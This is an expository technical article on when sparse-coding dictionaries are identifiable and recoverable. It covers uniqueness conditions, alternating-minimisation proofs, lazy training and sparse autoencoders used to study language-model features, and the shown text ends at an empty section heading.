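# Provable feature learning under sparse-coding models of data

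## The sparse-coding model of data and what it means to recover a feature

Sparse coding is a model of data in which every example is a sum of a few building blocks from a large shared set. A small patch of a photograph, for instance, might consist of three edges out of several hundred possible ones. Learning theorists use the model to study feature learning, in which a neural network learns during training to respond to particular properties of its input. Because the theorist chooses the building blocks, one can prove or refute the claim that a network has learned the features by comparing its trained weights with the blocks that generated the data. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for features inside language models, are based on the same model. Nobody knows a language model's building blocks beforehand, so how the theorems apply to it depends on exactly what each theorem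 proves can be recovered, and from what.

### The model and its terms

The model writes an input x, a list of d numbers, as

x = Mz + ξ.

The matrix M is the dictionary. Its D columns M₁, …, M_D are the atoms, usually scaled to length one. The vector z is the sparse code. It holds one coefficient per atom, and only about k of the D coefficients are nonzero. The last term, ξ, is noise.

Take four atoms in four dimensions:

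M₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), M₂ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1), M₃ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1), M₄ = ½(1, −1, −1, 1).

The code z = (2, 0, 0, −1) makes two atoms active and gives Mz = (0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5). No coordinate of this vector is zero, so the sparsity appears only when the vector is written in terms of the atoms. Noise of (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1) turns the input into x = (0.6, 1.4, 1.5, 0.6). Someone who knows the atoms can compute their inner products with x, which are 2.05, −0.05, 0.05 and −0.85. Discarding those smaller than 0.5 in absolute value leaves the correct two atoms, with roughly the correct coefficients.

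This works smoothly because the four atoms are orthogonal. Four dimensions allow at most four orthogonal directions, but many applications call for an overcomplete dictionary, which has more atoms than dimensions (D > d). Adding the four coordinate axes M₅ = (1, 0, 0, 0), …, M₈ = (0, 0, 0, 1) gives eight atoms in four dimensions, and each original atom has an inner product of ½ or −½ with each new one. This overlap creates ambiguity. The input (1, 1, 0, 0) equals both M₁ + M₂ and M₅ + M₆, so it has two equally sparse codes even when the dictionary is known.

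Theorems on overcomplete dictionaries therefore limit the overlap between atoms. In *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) call a dictionary of unit-length atoms μ-incoherent if no two atoms have an inner product above μ/√d. The eight-atom dictionary meets this condition with μ = 1, but in four dimensions the condition is weak because it allows overlaps of up to 1/2. The same construction in 1,024 dimensions has overlaps of at most 1/32, so its atoms are nearly orthogonal. The uniqueness conditions determine how many atoms can be active at once before ambiguity returns.

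High dimension also limits how much the noise affects any one coefficient. The form of the model used here comes from *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020), which takes D = d with orthogonal atoms and lets k grow to just under √d. The coefficients are independent, and each is either zero or between 1/√k and 1 in size. The noise vector may be longer than the signal. Suppose d = 10,000, k = 50, and the noise is Gaussian and about as long as the signal. The noise spreads over all directions, so it changes the inner product with any one atom by only about 1/√d = 0.01. The smallest active coefficient is about 0.14, so a threshold between the two values easily separates active coefficients from noise.

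The idea comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, fitted sparse codes to natural images to account for simple cells in the primary visual cortex, which respond to localised, oriented patterns. The learned atoms resembled these patterns. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), studied codes with more atoms than dimensions. Later work applied the model to speech and text. Word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, suggest a similar structure. In many of them, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is near the vector for "queen", as if royalty and gender each had a direction.

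Papers in this literature use "feature" in different senses. Allen-Zhu and Li use it for a neuron's weight vector. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use it for a property of the input. They consider three definitions without committing to one, including any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The sparse-coding model defines feature i as whatever the coefficient zᵢ measures, and the atom Mᵢ as its direction. Recovering the feature means finding that direction up to order, sign and scale. Order, sign and scale can't be determined, because renumbering the atoms along with their coefficients, flipping the sign of both Mᵢ and zᵢ, or doubling Mᵢ while halving zᵢ leaves every input unchanged.

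### The learner, and why its neurons must move

Most of the theorems concern a two-layer network with m hidden neurons,

f(x) = a₁ReLU(⟨w₁, x⟩ − b₁) + … + a_m ReLU(⟨w_m, x⟩ − b_m),

where ReLU(t) is t for positive t and zero otherwise. Each neuron has a weight vector wᵢ with as many entries as the input, so one can compare it directly with an atom. In the four-atom example, a neuron with weights M₁ and threshold b = 0.5 outputs 1.55 on the noisy input, and a neuron with weights M₂ outputs zero. A neuron aligned with an atom thus carries out the thresholding described above. A negative coefficient needs a neuron pointing the opposite way. Allen-Zhu and Li pair every neuron with its mirror image, a symmetry they assume in order to simplify their proofs.

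Training starts from random weights, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error on the training examples. In a classification task, the loss is computed from the inputs and labels, not from M. In 10,000 dimensions, a random weight vector has a cosine of about 0.01 with any given atom, and the best aligned of 10,000 random neurons reaches only about 0.04. Neuron-level recovery requires training to bring a neuron's cosine with an atom close to 1, so the neuron's final direction must be nearly perpendicular to its initial one.

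One influential theory of wide networks rules this out. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proves that as width goes to infinity, under a particular scaling of the weights, the network's predictions evolve according to a kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, that stays constant throughout training. In effect the network behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights w⁰:

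f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w⁰) + ⟨∇f(x; w⁰), w − w⁰⟩.

The gradients on the right depend only on the random starting point. Training chooses how to combine them and leaves them as they are.

A wide network can fit its data while each neuron's response barely changes. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) explains this with a short calculation. Under the kernel scaling, each output weight in a network of width m has size about 1/√m. The gradient for a neuron's incoming weights contains that output weight as a factor, so a training step changes the neuron's response by about 1/√m. The output sums m such changes, each multiplied by its output weight. Because each change is proportional to the weight that multiplies it, the contributions add up instead of cancelling, and their total is about m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1. With 10,000 neurons, each response moves by something like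 one per cent, while the prediction moves by an amount that does not shrink with width. Yang and Hu also prove that, in a broad family of scalings, any stable infinite-width limit whose predictions change at all either moves the hidden features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) show in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that a network can fit its training data without recovering the true features. They generated labels with a three-neuron network and trained a larger two-layer ReLU network on them. When the random initial weights were small, the trained neurons found the three true directions. When the initial weights were large, the network also reached nearly zero training error, but its weights hardly moved and it did not find those directions. In 100 dimensions, it also made worse predictions on new inputs. The scale of the initial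 weights caused the difference, so width alone does not determine whether a network recovers the features.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that the opposition between "lazy" and "feature-learning" networks is too crude, because the combined change over a whole hidden layer does not vanish in the wide limit, even though the change in each neuron does. This is a fair correction to the claim that lazy networks learn no representation at all. Neuron-level recovery, however, concerns individual weight vectors, which still stay at their initial values in this limit. Proofs of recovery must therefore follow the neurons outside the kernel regime. Allen-Zhu and Li, for example, draw the initial weights at a very small scale, so that the changes from training soon outweigh the initial values.

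### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

The vector x can also be the activations in one layer of a trained network. The dictionary then consists of the directions along which the network stores features, and there is reason to expect it to be overcomplete. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important in orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions as overlapping directions is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the findings extend to real networks.

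Superposition is useful only if the features can be recovered. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features stored in one number. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores h = z₁ − z₂. Reading z₁ as ReLU(h) and z₂ as ReLU(−h) fails only when both features are active and cancel, which is rare when p is small. At p = 0.05 this nonlinear readout explains about 95 per cent of the variance of each feature, while the best linear readout explains at most 50 per cent, however rare the features are.

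A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained afterwards, that tries to undo the packing. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into m latent activations ẑ, with m usually much larger than d, and its decoder rebuilds x from them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard form as

ẑ = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec ẑ + b_pre,

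with the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ẑ‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations times a constant λ, and it pushes most of them to zero. Each latent's decoder direction is a column of W_dec, and these columns are the candidate atoms. Training has to fix their length in some way, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

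The L1 penalty makes the coefficient of every active latent too small. For a single latent with true coefficient a, minimising (a − c)² + λc gives c = a − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 a coefficient of 2 is estimated as 1.9. The TopK form avoids this by keeping the k largest latent activations, setting the others to zero and training on the reconstruction error alone. It also lets the researcher choose k directly instead of searching for the right λ. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructs better at equal sparsity, and they trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

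An SAE closely resembles sparse coding, with W_dec in place of M and ẑ in place of z. But classical sparse coding searches for the best code for each input, whereas an SAE computes its code in a single pass, with one linear map and a cut-off. In the eight-atom dictionary above, an input consisting of M₁ alone has an inner product of ½ with all four coordinate axes. If the encoder's weights are the atoms themselves, its cut-off has to exceed ½ to keep the latents for those axes at zero, and it then misses any atom whose true coefficient is below the cut-off.

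### Four claims about recovery

Statements of the form "the features are recoverable" can mean at least four things.

| Claim | What it is about | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | The data | No other dictionary explains the data with equally sparse codes, apart from changes of order, sign and scale |
| Algorithmic recovery | A procedure designed to find dictionaries | Its output approaches M, given a feasible amount of data and computing time |
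| Neuron-level recovery | A network trained for another task, such as classification | Individual neurons' weights point along individual atoms of the data |
| Autoencoder recovery | An SAE trained on another network's activations | Its decoder directions match the directions in which that network stores features |

Identifiability is defined without reference to any algorithm or network. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that none of linear representation, superposition or low reconstruction error guarantees a unique dictionary. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an autoencoder with unlimited latents, only one active at a time, reconstructs everything perfectly by spreading its directions densely through the space, yet reveals no structure.

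Even a unique dictionary may be hard to find, so algorithms for recovering it need their own proofs. Arora and colleagues give one for a method that alternates between estimating the codes and correcting the dictionary. Such algorithms are designed to find M, and Allen-Zhu and Li observe that they have little in common with training a neural network. A classifier is trained to predict labels, so any alignment between its neurons and the atoms is a by-product of gradient descent and has to be derived from the training dynamics.

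Inferring codes from a known dictionary can be much easier than learning the dictionary, as *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found on synthetic data in a study of compositional generalisation. A standard solver given the true dictionary inferred the codes almost perfectly at every scale tested, with an accuracy of at least 0.97 on inputs unlike the training data. A classical dictionary-learning algorithm did well with up to 1,000 hidden concepts. The SAEs learned substantially wrong decoder directions, and giving them a better method of inferring codes did not help because the errors were in the dictionary.

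Recovering features with an autoencoder also assumes that the network has a dictionary to find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) assume that a language model's activations are sparse combinations of unknown "ground truth network features". They justify the L1 penalty by citing earlier results in which it recovered the features that had generated the data. The generator was known in those results but is a hypothesis for a language model, so the justification holds only to the extent that the hypothesis does.

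Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, accept that nobody can check recovery of the true concepts without access to them, so they define identifiability for SAEs as agreement between independent training runs, in both dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. This property is weaker than the uniqueness in the table, but it can be measured on real activations. If two runs learn different dictionaries, at least one of them has missed the true one, if there is one. Different codes alone do not show this, because Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well with different codes. Even when two runs agree well, both may have made the same mistake.

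## Conditions under which sparsity makes the dictionary unique

Suppose that the D coefficients in a code are independent standard Gaussian variables, that D = d, and that there is no noise. A cloud of such codes looks the same from every angle, so applying any rotation matrix R turns it into another cloud of independent standard Gaussian codes. Because

Mz = (MRᵀ)(Rz),

the dictionary MRᵀ produces exactly the same distribution of inputs as M. Both give mean zero and covariance MMᵀ, and a Gaussian distribution has no further properties that could separate them. Collecting more data doesn't help.

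A two-dimensional example shows how sparsity removes this ambiguity. Let the true atoms be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the alternative dictionary be the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. With Gaussian codes, the two dictionaries are indistinguishable. Suppose instead that the codes are 1-sparse, so that each input uses one atom, picked at random, with a random coefficient of mean zero and variance 2. The data have the same mean and covariance as before, but every input now lies on one of two lines. The input (2, 0) is twice the first true atom, but in the rotated dictionary it is a sum of both atoms, each with coefficient √2. Any two-atom dictionary that represents every input with one active atom must have an atom along each line, so it is unique up to order, sign and scale.

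This argument needs only one input on each line. Checking that a 1-sparse model fits takes more data, because any two inputs, even two drawn from the Gaussian cloud, lie on two lines through the origin. Uniqueness theorems assume that the sparse model holds. They also require k to be smaller than d, because any two non-parallel atoms can represent every point in the plane if both coefficients may be nonzero.

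### When a known dictionary gives a unique code

In the eight-atom dictionary of the previous section, M₁ + M₂ and M₅ + M₆ give the same input, so M₁ + M₂ − M₅ − M₆ = 0, a linear dependence among four atoms. Every ambiguity of this kind comes from such a dependence, so the size of the smallest one matters. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, which is four in this example.

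Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, show that a code with fewer than spark/2 active atoms is the unique sparsest code for its input. If a different code z′ gives the same input as z, then M(z − z′) = 0, so z − z′ has at least as many nonzero entries as the spark. z and z′ must therefore have at least that many nonzero entries in total, so if z has fewer than spark/2, z′ has more. In the eight-atom dictionary, this guarantees uniqueness for codes with one active atom but not for codes with two.

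The spark can be as large as d + 1, and a dictionary with random Gaussian entries reaches this value with probability one. Every code with at most d/2 active atoms is then unique, however many atoms there are. Verifying the spark condition for a particular dictionary is NP-hard (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016, *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*), so no known method does it efficiently for large dictionaries in general.

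Mutual coherence is a cruder measure that anyone can compute. It is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms, written μ. (The μ of Arora and colleagues in the previous section is this number times √d.) Take p atoms of length one and tabulate their inner products. The diagonal entries are 1 and the others are at most μ in size. If (p − 1)μ < 1, each diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row, and this forces the p atoms to be linearly independent. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and a code is unique whenever

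k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

For the eight atoms, μ = 1/2 and the bound is 1.5. The 1,024-dimensional version has μ = 1/32 and a bound of 16.5, so up to 16 atoms can be active. Because that dictionary joins two orthogonal bases, the sharper condition k < 1/μ applies and raises the limit to 31. The ambiguity returns at 32 because some set of 32 coordinate axes has the same sum as some set of 32 atoms from the other basis.

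Coherence depends only on the most similar pair of atoms, so a uniqueness bound based on it can be much too strict. Bruckstein and colleagues considered a random Gaussian dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions. Its spark of 101 makes codes with up to 50 active atoms unique. Its coherence of 0.424 gives a bound of about 1.7, which guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one active atom. In simulations, two standard methods for finding sparse codes succeeded with up to 26 active atoms.

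Spark has the opposite weakness, because it ignores near-dependence. A few atoms may almost cancel without cancelling exactly, and a little noise then confuses one code with another. The restricted isometry property deals with this. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, write it as

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Mz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s nonzero entries. Two k-sparse codes differ in at most 2k entries. If the property holds for s = 2k with δ below 1, different codes must give different inputs, and codes that are far apart give inputs that are far apart. Candès and Tao proved that δ = 0.41 is small enough for a practical method, minimising the sum of absolute coefficients, to find the unique k-sparse code. With high probability, random dictionaries have the property for a number of active atoms proportional to d, at a fixed ratio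 of atoms to dimensions. Computing δ for a given dictionary is generally intractable, though coherence provides an upper bound.

Low coherence also limits the error that noise can cause in the code. If the noise has length at most ε and k satisfies the coherence bound, the sparsest code that fits the input to within ε lies within 2ε/√(1 − μ(2k − 1)) of the true one. With μ = 1/32 and k = 10, this is about 3.1ε. The guarantee allows for the worst possible noise, so it is useless for Allen-Zhu and Li's inputs, whose random noise may be longer than the signal.

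### When the data determine the dictionary

When the dictionary is unknown, a single input cannot determine it, because one could always make that input an atom. Uniqueness depends on the whole collection of inputs, especially on which sets of atoms are active together in an input. Such a set is called the input's support.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, gave the classical uniqueness result for noiseless data. It requires the dictionary to have a spark above 2k. Every input must have exactly k active atoms, and every possible set of k atoms must be the support of at least k + 1 inputs. Any k + 1 inputs with the same support must span k dimensions, and k + 1 inputs with different supports must span k + 1. The minimum number of inputs is therefore (k + 1) times the number of ways to choose k atoms from a dictionary of D atoms. For 1,000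 atoms, this is about 665 million inputs at k = 3 and about 3 × 10²⁴ at k = 10.

Their theorem puts similar conditions on the rival dictionary and its codes, which nobody can check in advance. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) removes these conditions. It shows that any dictionary of D atoms that gives every input a k-sparse code must equal M up to order, sign and scale. If the coefficients are random, k + 1 inputs per support still suffice with probability one.

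The case of three independent atoms in three dimensions with k = 2 illustrates the idea of the proof. The inputs lie on three planes through the origin, one for each pair of atoms. Another dictionary of three atoms can also produce only three planes with 2-sparse codes, so if it fits enough inputs on each plane, its planes must be the same three. The plane of atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane of atoms 1 and 3 along the direction of atom 1, and the other atoms are found the same way. The second dictionary's atoms are also where its planes meet, so its atoms lie along the same three lines.

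Inputs with the same support generally span a k-dimensional subspace. Hillar and Sommer's first theorem uses enough inputs per support that, by the pigeonhole principle, at least k of them also share a support in the alternative dictionary's code. Those k inputs span the subspaces for both supports, so the two subspaces are equal. Intersecting the k-dimensional subspaces gives matching subspaces of dimension k − 1, and repeating this step eventually gives matching lines. The spark condition ensures that subspaces intersect only in the span of the atoms they share.

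This argument requires only enough of the possible supports to isolate each atom by intersection, meaning that the supports containing atom i have no other atom in common. Garfinkle and Hillar call this the singleton intersection property. For example, if 100 atoms are arranged in a 10 × 10 grid and the supports are the ten rows and ten columns, each atom is the only one shared by its row and its column, so 20 supports can replace the 17 trillion possible sets of ten. Garfinkle and Hillar also allow noise, and their bound on the error in the recovered atoms is proportional to the noise.

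The theorem also holds when the fitted dictionary has too many atoms, which is useful because nobody knows the right number for real data. In the grid example, fitting 105 atoms is guaranteed to recover at least 95 of the true 100 if the noise is small enough and there are enough inputs. But the theorem still requires more than 150 trillion inputs on each of the 20 supports. In simulations of small cases, a small fraction of the required number was nearly always enough. The number of inputs actually needed is an open problem.

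### Whether training could settle on the true dictionary

These theorems apply to any method that ends with a k-sparse code for every input. They don't show that a method will find such codes, and Hillar and Sommer explicitly leave convergence open. Dictionary learning is nonconvex, so gradient descent may stop at a poor solution even when only one dictionary fits the data perfectly. At a minimum, training should stay at the true dictionary once it reaches it.

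In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass study when this holds for a criterion close to the one used for sparse autoencoders. Among all dictionaries with unit-length atoms that reproduce the data exactly, they look for the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values. They assume that each coefficient is nonzero with probability p, independently of the others, and that the nonzero coefficients are Gaussian.

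Two atoms show what can go wrong. Let their cosine be c > 0, and let an input be aM₁ + bM₂. Push M₁ slightly away from M₂, to M₁ − tM₂ for a small positive t, and rescale it to length one. To reproduce the same input, the coefficients must change to about a(1 − tc) and b + ta. The first has shrunk by tc|a|. If b was zero, the second has grown by t|a|. If b was not zero, the second is as likely to shrink as to grow, and the changes average out. Over many inputs the average change in the total is

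t|a|(1 − p − c).

The true dictionary scores better than nearby dictionaries only if c < 1 − p, where c is the cosine between two atoms and p is the probability that each is active. Zeros in the code favour the true dictionary, because moving an atom turns them into nonzero coefficients and raises the total that the criterion minimizes. Overlap between atoms counteracts this effect. For example, when c = 0.6 and p = 0.5, a false pair of atoms that is closer to orthogonal gives a lower total than the true pair.

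Gribonval and Schnass prove a version of this condition for a basis of any size, with c replaced by the square root of the sum of an atom's squared overlaps with all the others. The number of inputs needed grows only like D log D, which is about 7,000 for 1,000 atoms, multiplied by a constant that depends on the sparsity. This figure is not directly comparable with 3 × 10²⁴, because the result concerns only a local minimum, for a dictionary that is not overcomplete and data without noise, and does not rule out other minima elsewhere.

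In two dimensions, experimental results were better than the theorem guarantees. Gribonval and Schnass generated 1,000 inputs with p = 0.7, so that about half used both atoms, and mapped the criterion over all pairs of directions. The only minima were the true dictionary and the same dictionary with its two atoms swapped. Their paper leaves open whether anything similar holds in high dimensions.

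### What defeats uniqueness

The most serious obstacle to uniqueness is atoms that always occur together. Suppose M₁ and M₂ are active in exactly the same inputs. If their coefficients vary independently, the data determine the plane that the two atoms span, but any other two non-parallel vectors in that plane would fit the data equally well. If the coefficients always have the same ratio, a single merged atom can replace both and gives a sparser representation. More data would not help in either case, nor would orthogonal atoms.

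One-sided dependence is enough to cause trouble. Let M₂ occur only in the company of M₁, while M₁ sometimes occurs without it. The data can still determine M₁, but

3M₁ + 2M₂ = M₁ + 2(M₁ + M₂),

and the same rearrangement works for every input in which M₂ is active. Replacing M₂ by M₁ + M₂ therefore never increases the number of active atoms. The singleton intersection property rules this case out, since every support that contains atom 2 also contains atom 1.

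Ordinary concepts often occur only when another concept does. Every dog is an animal, so a feature for dogs would occur only together with a feature for animals. A combined atom for "animal and dog" describes a dog with one active atom instead of two. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) also concludes, without assuming any particular source of the data, that no feature in an optimal dictionary is active only when another is. The paper uses this to explain why a feature for base64 text in a small sparse autoencoder can be replaced in a larger one by separate features for digits in base64 and letters in base64. This splitting would happen even if the network represented base64 as a single general feature, so it is not evidence that the network lacks that feature.

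Uniqueness can fail for a different reason when codes are dense. As k approaches d, more dictionaries can fit the data, and at k = d every basis can. Even when k is below d, denser codes require more data. In Gribonval and Schnass's simulations with three orthogonal atoms, the true basis was a local minimum for a sample of 20 inputs at p = 0.5, but not for a sample of 100 at p = 0.9.

Near-parallel atoms do not violate the spark condition, so without noise, codes can still be unique. In practice, the atoms are hard to tell apart, because two unit-length atoms with a cosine of 0.99 are only 0.14 apart, and noise of that length can turn one into the other. Overlap also makes co-occurrence more damaging. Dorrell studies nonnegative codes, as in a sparse autoencoder, and finds that two features that are never off at the same time become unstable when their directions are strongly aligned. They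 largely explain the same data, so merging them loses little. When he trained two-atom dictionaries on such data, the features were stable only where his condition for stability held.

### Nonlinear generators

The theorems so far assume that inputs depend linearly on the code. If x = g(z) for an unknown nonlinear function g, even independent latent variables are not identifiable in general, because infinitely many nonlinear changes of coordinates keep them independent. Several papers restore uniqueness by assuming sparse connections instead of a sparse code, so all the latent variables may be active in every input.

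In *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (2022), Moran, Sridhar and colleagues let each observed coordinate depend on only a few latent variables. Their main assumption is that every latent variable has at least two "anchor" coordinates, which depend on it alone and in the same way. In film ratings, for example, each underlying taste must have at least two films whose ratings reflect only that taste.

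Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, do not require anchors. They assume independent latent variables, a smooth invertible g with as many outputs as inputs, and a condition they call structural sparsity, which requires that for each latent variable, some group of observed coordinates has that variable as its only common influence. This is the singleton intersection property with the roles exchanged. Intersecting the lists of influences on different coordinates isolates a latent variable, just as intersecting the supports of different inputs isolated an atom in the grid example. A 2023 extension by Zheng and Zhang allows more observed coordinates than latent variables and covers cases where only some latent variables satisfy the condition.

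*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle et al., 2022) assumes that each latent variable depends on only a few of the latent variables at earlier times, or on a few external actions. Every latent variable may still affect every observed coordinate. The uniqueness result also requires that the observations, without their noise, determine the latent variables, that the influences vary enough, and that the graph of dependences separates each variable from the others.

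Nonlinear results guarantee a weaker form of recovery than the linear theorems. They generally identify the latent variables only up to reordering and an invertible distortion of each variable's values, whereas in the linear theorems that distortion is just a change of sign and scale. The nonlinear results also need at least as many observed coordinates as latent variables, which excludes superposition. Identifiability conditions written for sparse autoencoders, such as those in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025), keep the linear model and allow more latent variables than observed coordinates (D > d).

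## Algorithms designed to recover a dictionary

An algorithm that recovers an unknown dictionary must also estimate the codes. Each is easy to estimate when the other is known; for instance, least squares gives the dictionary from the codes. Alternating minimisation starts from a guess at the dictionary, then improves the codes and the dictionary in turn.

### Alternating minimisation

Let M̂ be the current estimate of the dictionary. In each round, the algorithm finds a sparse code ẑ for every input as if M̂ were correct, then holds those codes fixed and updates M̂ to reconstruct the inputs better. Olshausen and Field updated M̂ with a gradient step. The Method of Optimal Directions (MOD), a popular later version, solves the full least-squares problem for M̂ in every round.

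By 2015 practitioners regarded sparse coding as solved, Arora and colleagues report, although nobody could explain why these heuristics worked. Algorithms with proofs existed, but they were slower, needed more data and found worse dictionaries. Arora and colleagues therefore analysed a simple version of the heuristic:

ẑ = threshold(M̂ᵀx)

M̂ᵢ ← M̂ᵢ + η · average of (x − M̂ẑ) sign(ẑᵢ)

The threshold function sets every entry with magnitude below C/2 to zero, where C is the smallest magnitude a nonzero coefficient can have. The residual x − M̂ẑ is the part of the input that the current dictionary does not reconstruct. Each active column moves towards the residual if its coefficient is positive and away from it if negative, and η sets the step size. Arora and colleagues call the algorithm neurally plausible because a simple network could store M̂ in its connections and carry out both steps.

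Their theorem has five main conditions:

- The atoms have length one and are μ-incoherent, D is at most a constant multiple of d, and the largest singular value of M is of order √(D/d).
- Each atom is active with probability of order k/D, and each pair of atoms with probability of order k²/D². This excludes atoms that always occur together.
- The nonzero coefficients have mean zero, variance one and size at least C. They are pairwise independent and rarely very large.
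- k is at most a small constant times √d/(μ log d).
- Up to order and sign, every column of the starting dictionary lies within δ of its atom, where δ is a small constant divided by log d. The largest singular value of M̂ − M is at most twice that of M.

Suppose that each round uses a fresh sample of about Dk inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a suitable step size. After s rounds, the expected squared error of every column is then at most

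(1 − τ)ˢ × (initial squared error) + O(k/d)

for some τ between 0 and 1/2. The error shrinks geometrically until it is of order √(k/d), which is about 0.03 for d = 10,000 and k = 10 if the hidden constant is 1.

### Why each step leads towards the true atoms

The proof begins with the codes. The inner product that decides whether atom i counts as active is

⟨M̂ᵢ, x⟩ = λᵢzᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨M̂ᵢ, Mⱼ⟩zⱼ, with λᵢ = ⟨M̂ᵢ, Mᵢ⟩.

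If atom i is active, the first term has size at least (1 − δ²/2)C, which is nearly C. The sum is interference from the other active atoms. Incoherence and the good initial estimate keep its variance below a small constant divided by log D, low enough that all D interference terms stay under C/4 with high probability. A cut-off at C/2 then finds exactly the active atoms and their signs, even though the estimated coefficients are slightly wrong.

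Now take the inputs in which atom i is active, multiply each by the sign of zᵢ, and average. The other coefficients have mean zero, so their contributions cancel and the average is a multiple of Mᵢ. The same averaging applied to the reconstructions M̂ẑ leaves mainly the same multiple of λᵢM̂ᵢ. On average, column i therefore moves in the direction

Mᵢ − λᵢM̂ᵢ − eᵢ,

where eᵢ comes from the overlap of Mᵢ with the other columns and has length at most of order k/d.

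For example, suppose the true atom is (1, 0) and the estimate is (0.8, 0.6), which has a much larger error than the theorem allows. Then λᵢ = 0.8 and, ignoring eᵢ, the estimate moves in the direction (0.36, −0.48). This is about 18 degrees from (0.2, −0.6), the direction straight to the true atom. Adding half of (0.36, −0.48) to the estimate gives (0.98, 0.36) and reduces its distance to the atom from 0.63 to 0.36.

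An exact gradient is unnecessary. If the true codes were available, the squared error ‖x − M̂z‖², averaged over the data, would be a convex function of M̂ with its minimum at M. The algorithm cannot compute the gradient of this function, but its steps only need to point roughly the right way. Arora and colleagues express this requirement for a step direction v as

⟨v, Mᵢ − M̂ᵢ⟩ ≥ α‖Mᵢ − M̂ᵢ‖² + β‖v‖² − ε.

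Expanding the square shows that after a step of size η ≤ 2β, the squared distance is at most (1 − 2αη) times its old value, plus 2ηε. The constant ε allows for the bias eᵢ, which stops the error from reaching zero even with unlimited data. A modified algorithm removes nearly all of this bias. When it updates column i, it decodes with copies of the other columns after subtracting their components along M̂ᵢ. Its final error is smaller than any fixed power of 1/d.

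The sparsity limit comes from the thresholding step. For d = 10,000, √d/log d is about 11, before dividing by μ and applying the unknown constant. If something else supplied the correct signs, the analysis of the update would hold for k close to d, up to logarithmic factors. But Arora and colleagues remark that alternating minimisation does not seem to work much beyond the proven limit in practice either.

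These proofs also assume no noise. Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2017), in *Provably Accurate Double-Sparse Coding*, add Gaussian noise and find that the required number of samples grows from about Dk to about Dk + σ²Dd²/k, where σ² is the noise variance per coordinate. With d = D = 10,000 and k = 10, a noise vector about as long as one atom raises the requirement roughly a hundredfold.

### Where the starting dictionary comes from

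Arora and colleagues obtain the starting dictionary from a separate procedure. It picks two inputs u and v and computes, over a fresh sample, the average of

⟨x, u⟩⟨x, v⟩ xxᵀ.

Suppose u and v share exactly one active atom, Mᵢ. When a new input x contains that atom, both inner products tend to be large, and their product has the same sign whether zᵢ is positive or negative. An atom that occurs in u but not in v makes only one of them large. A multiple of MᵢMᵢᵀ therefore dominates the average, so the average's leading singular vector lies close to Mᵢ.

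The procedure uses singular values to identify pairs that share one atom, since a suitable pair gives one large value and a much smaller second one. With 1,000 atoms and ten active at a time, about 9 per cent of pairs qualify. The procedure keeps each new vector unless it nearly repeats an earlier one, and it stops once it has D of them. Under a slightly stricter incoherence condition, the result is close enough to M for the theorem to apply. Together the two stages recover an overcomplete dictionary in polynomial time, without needing a starting estimate from another source.

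### Methods that need no starting guess

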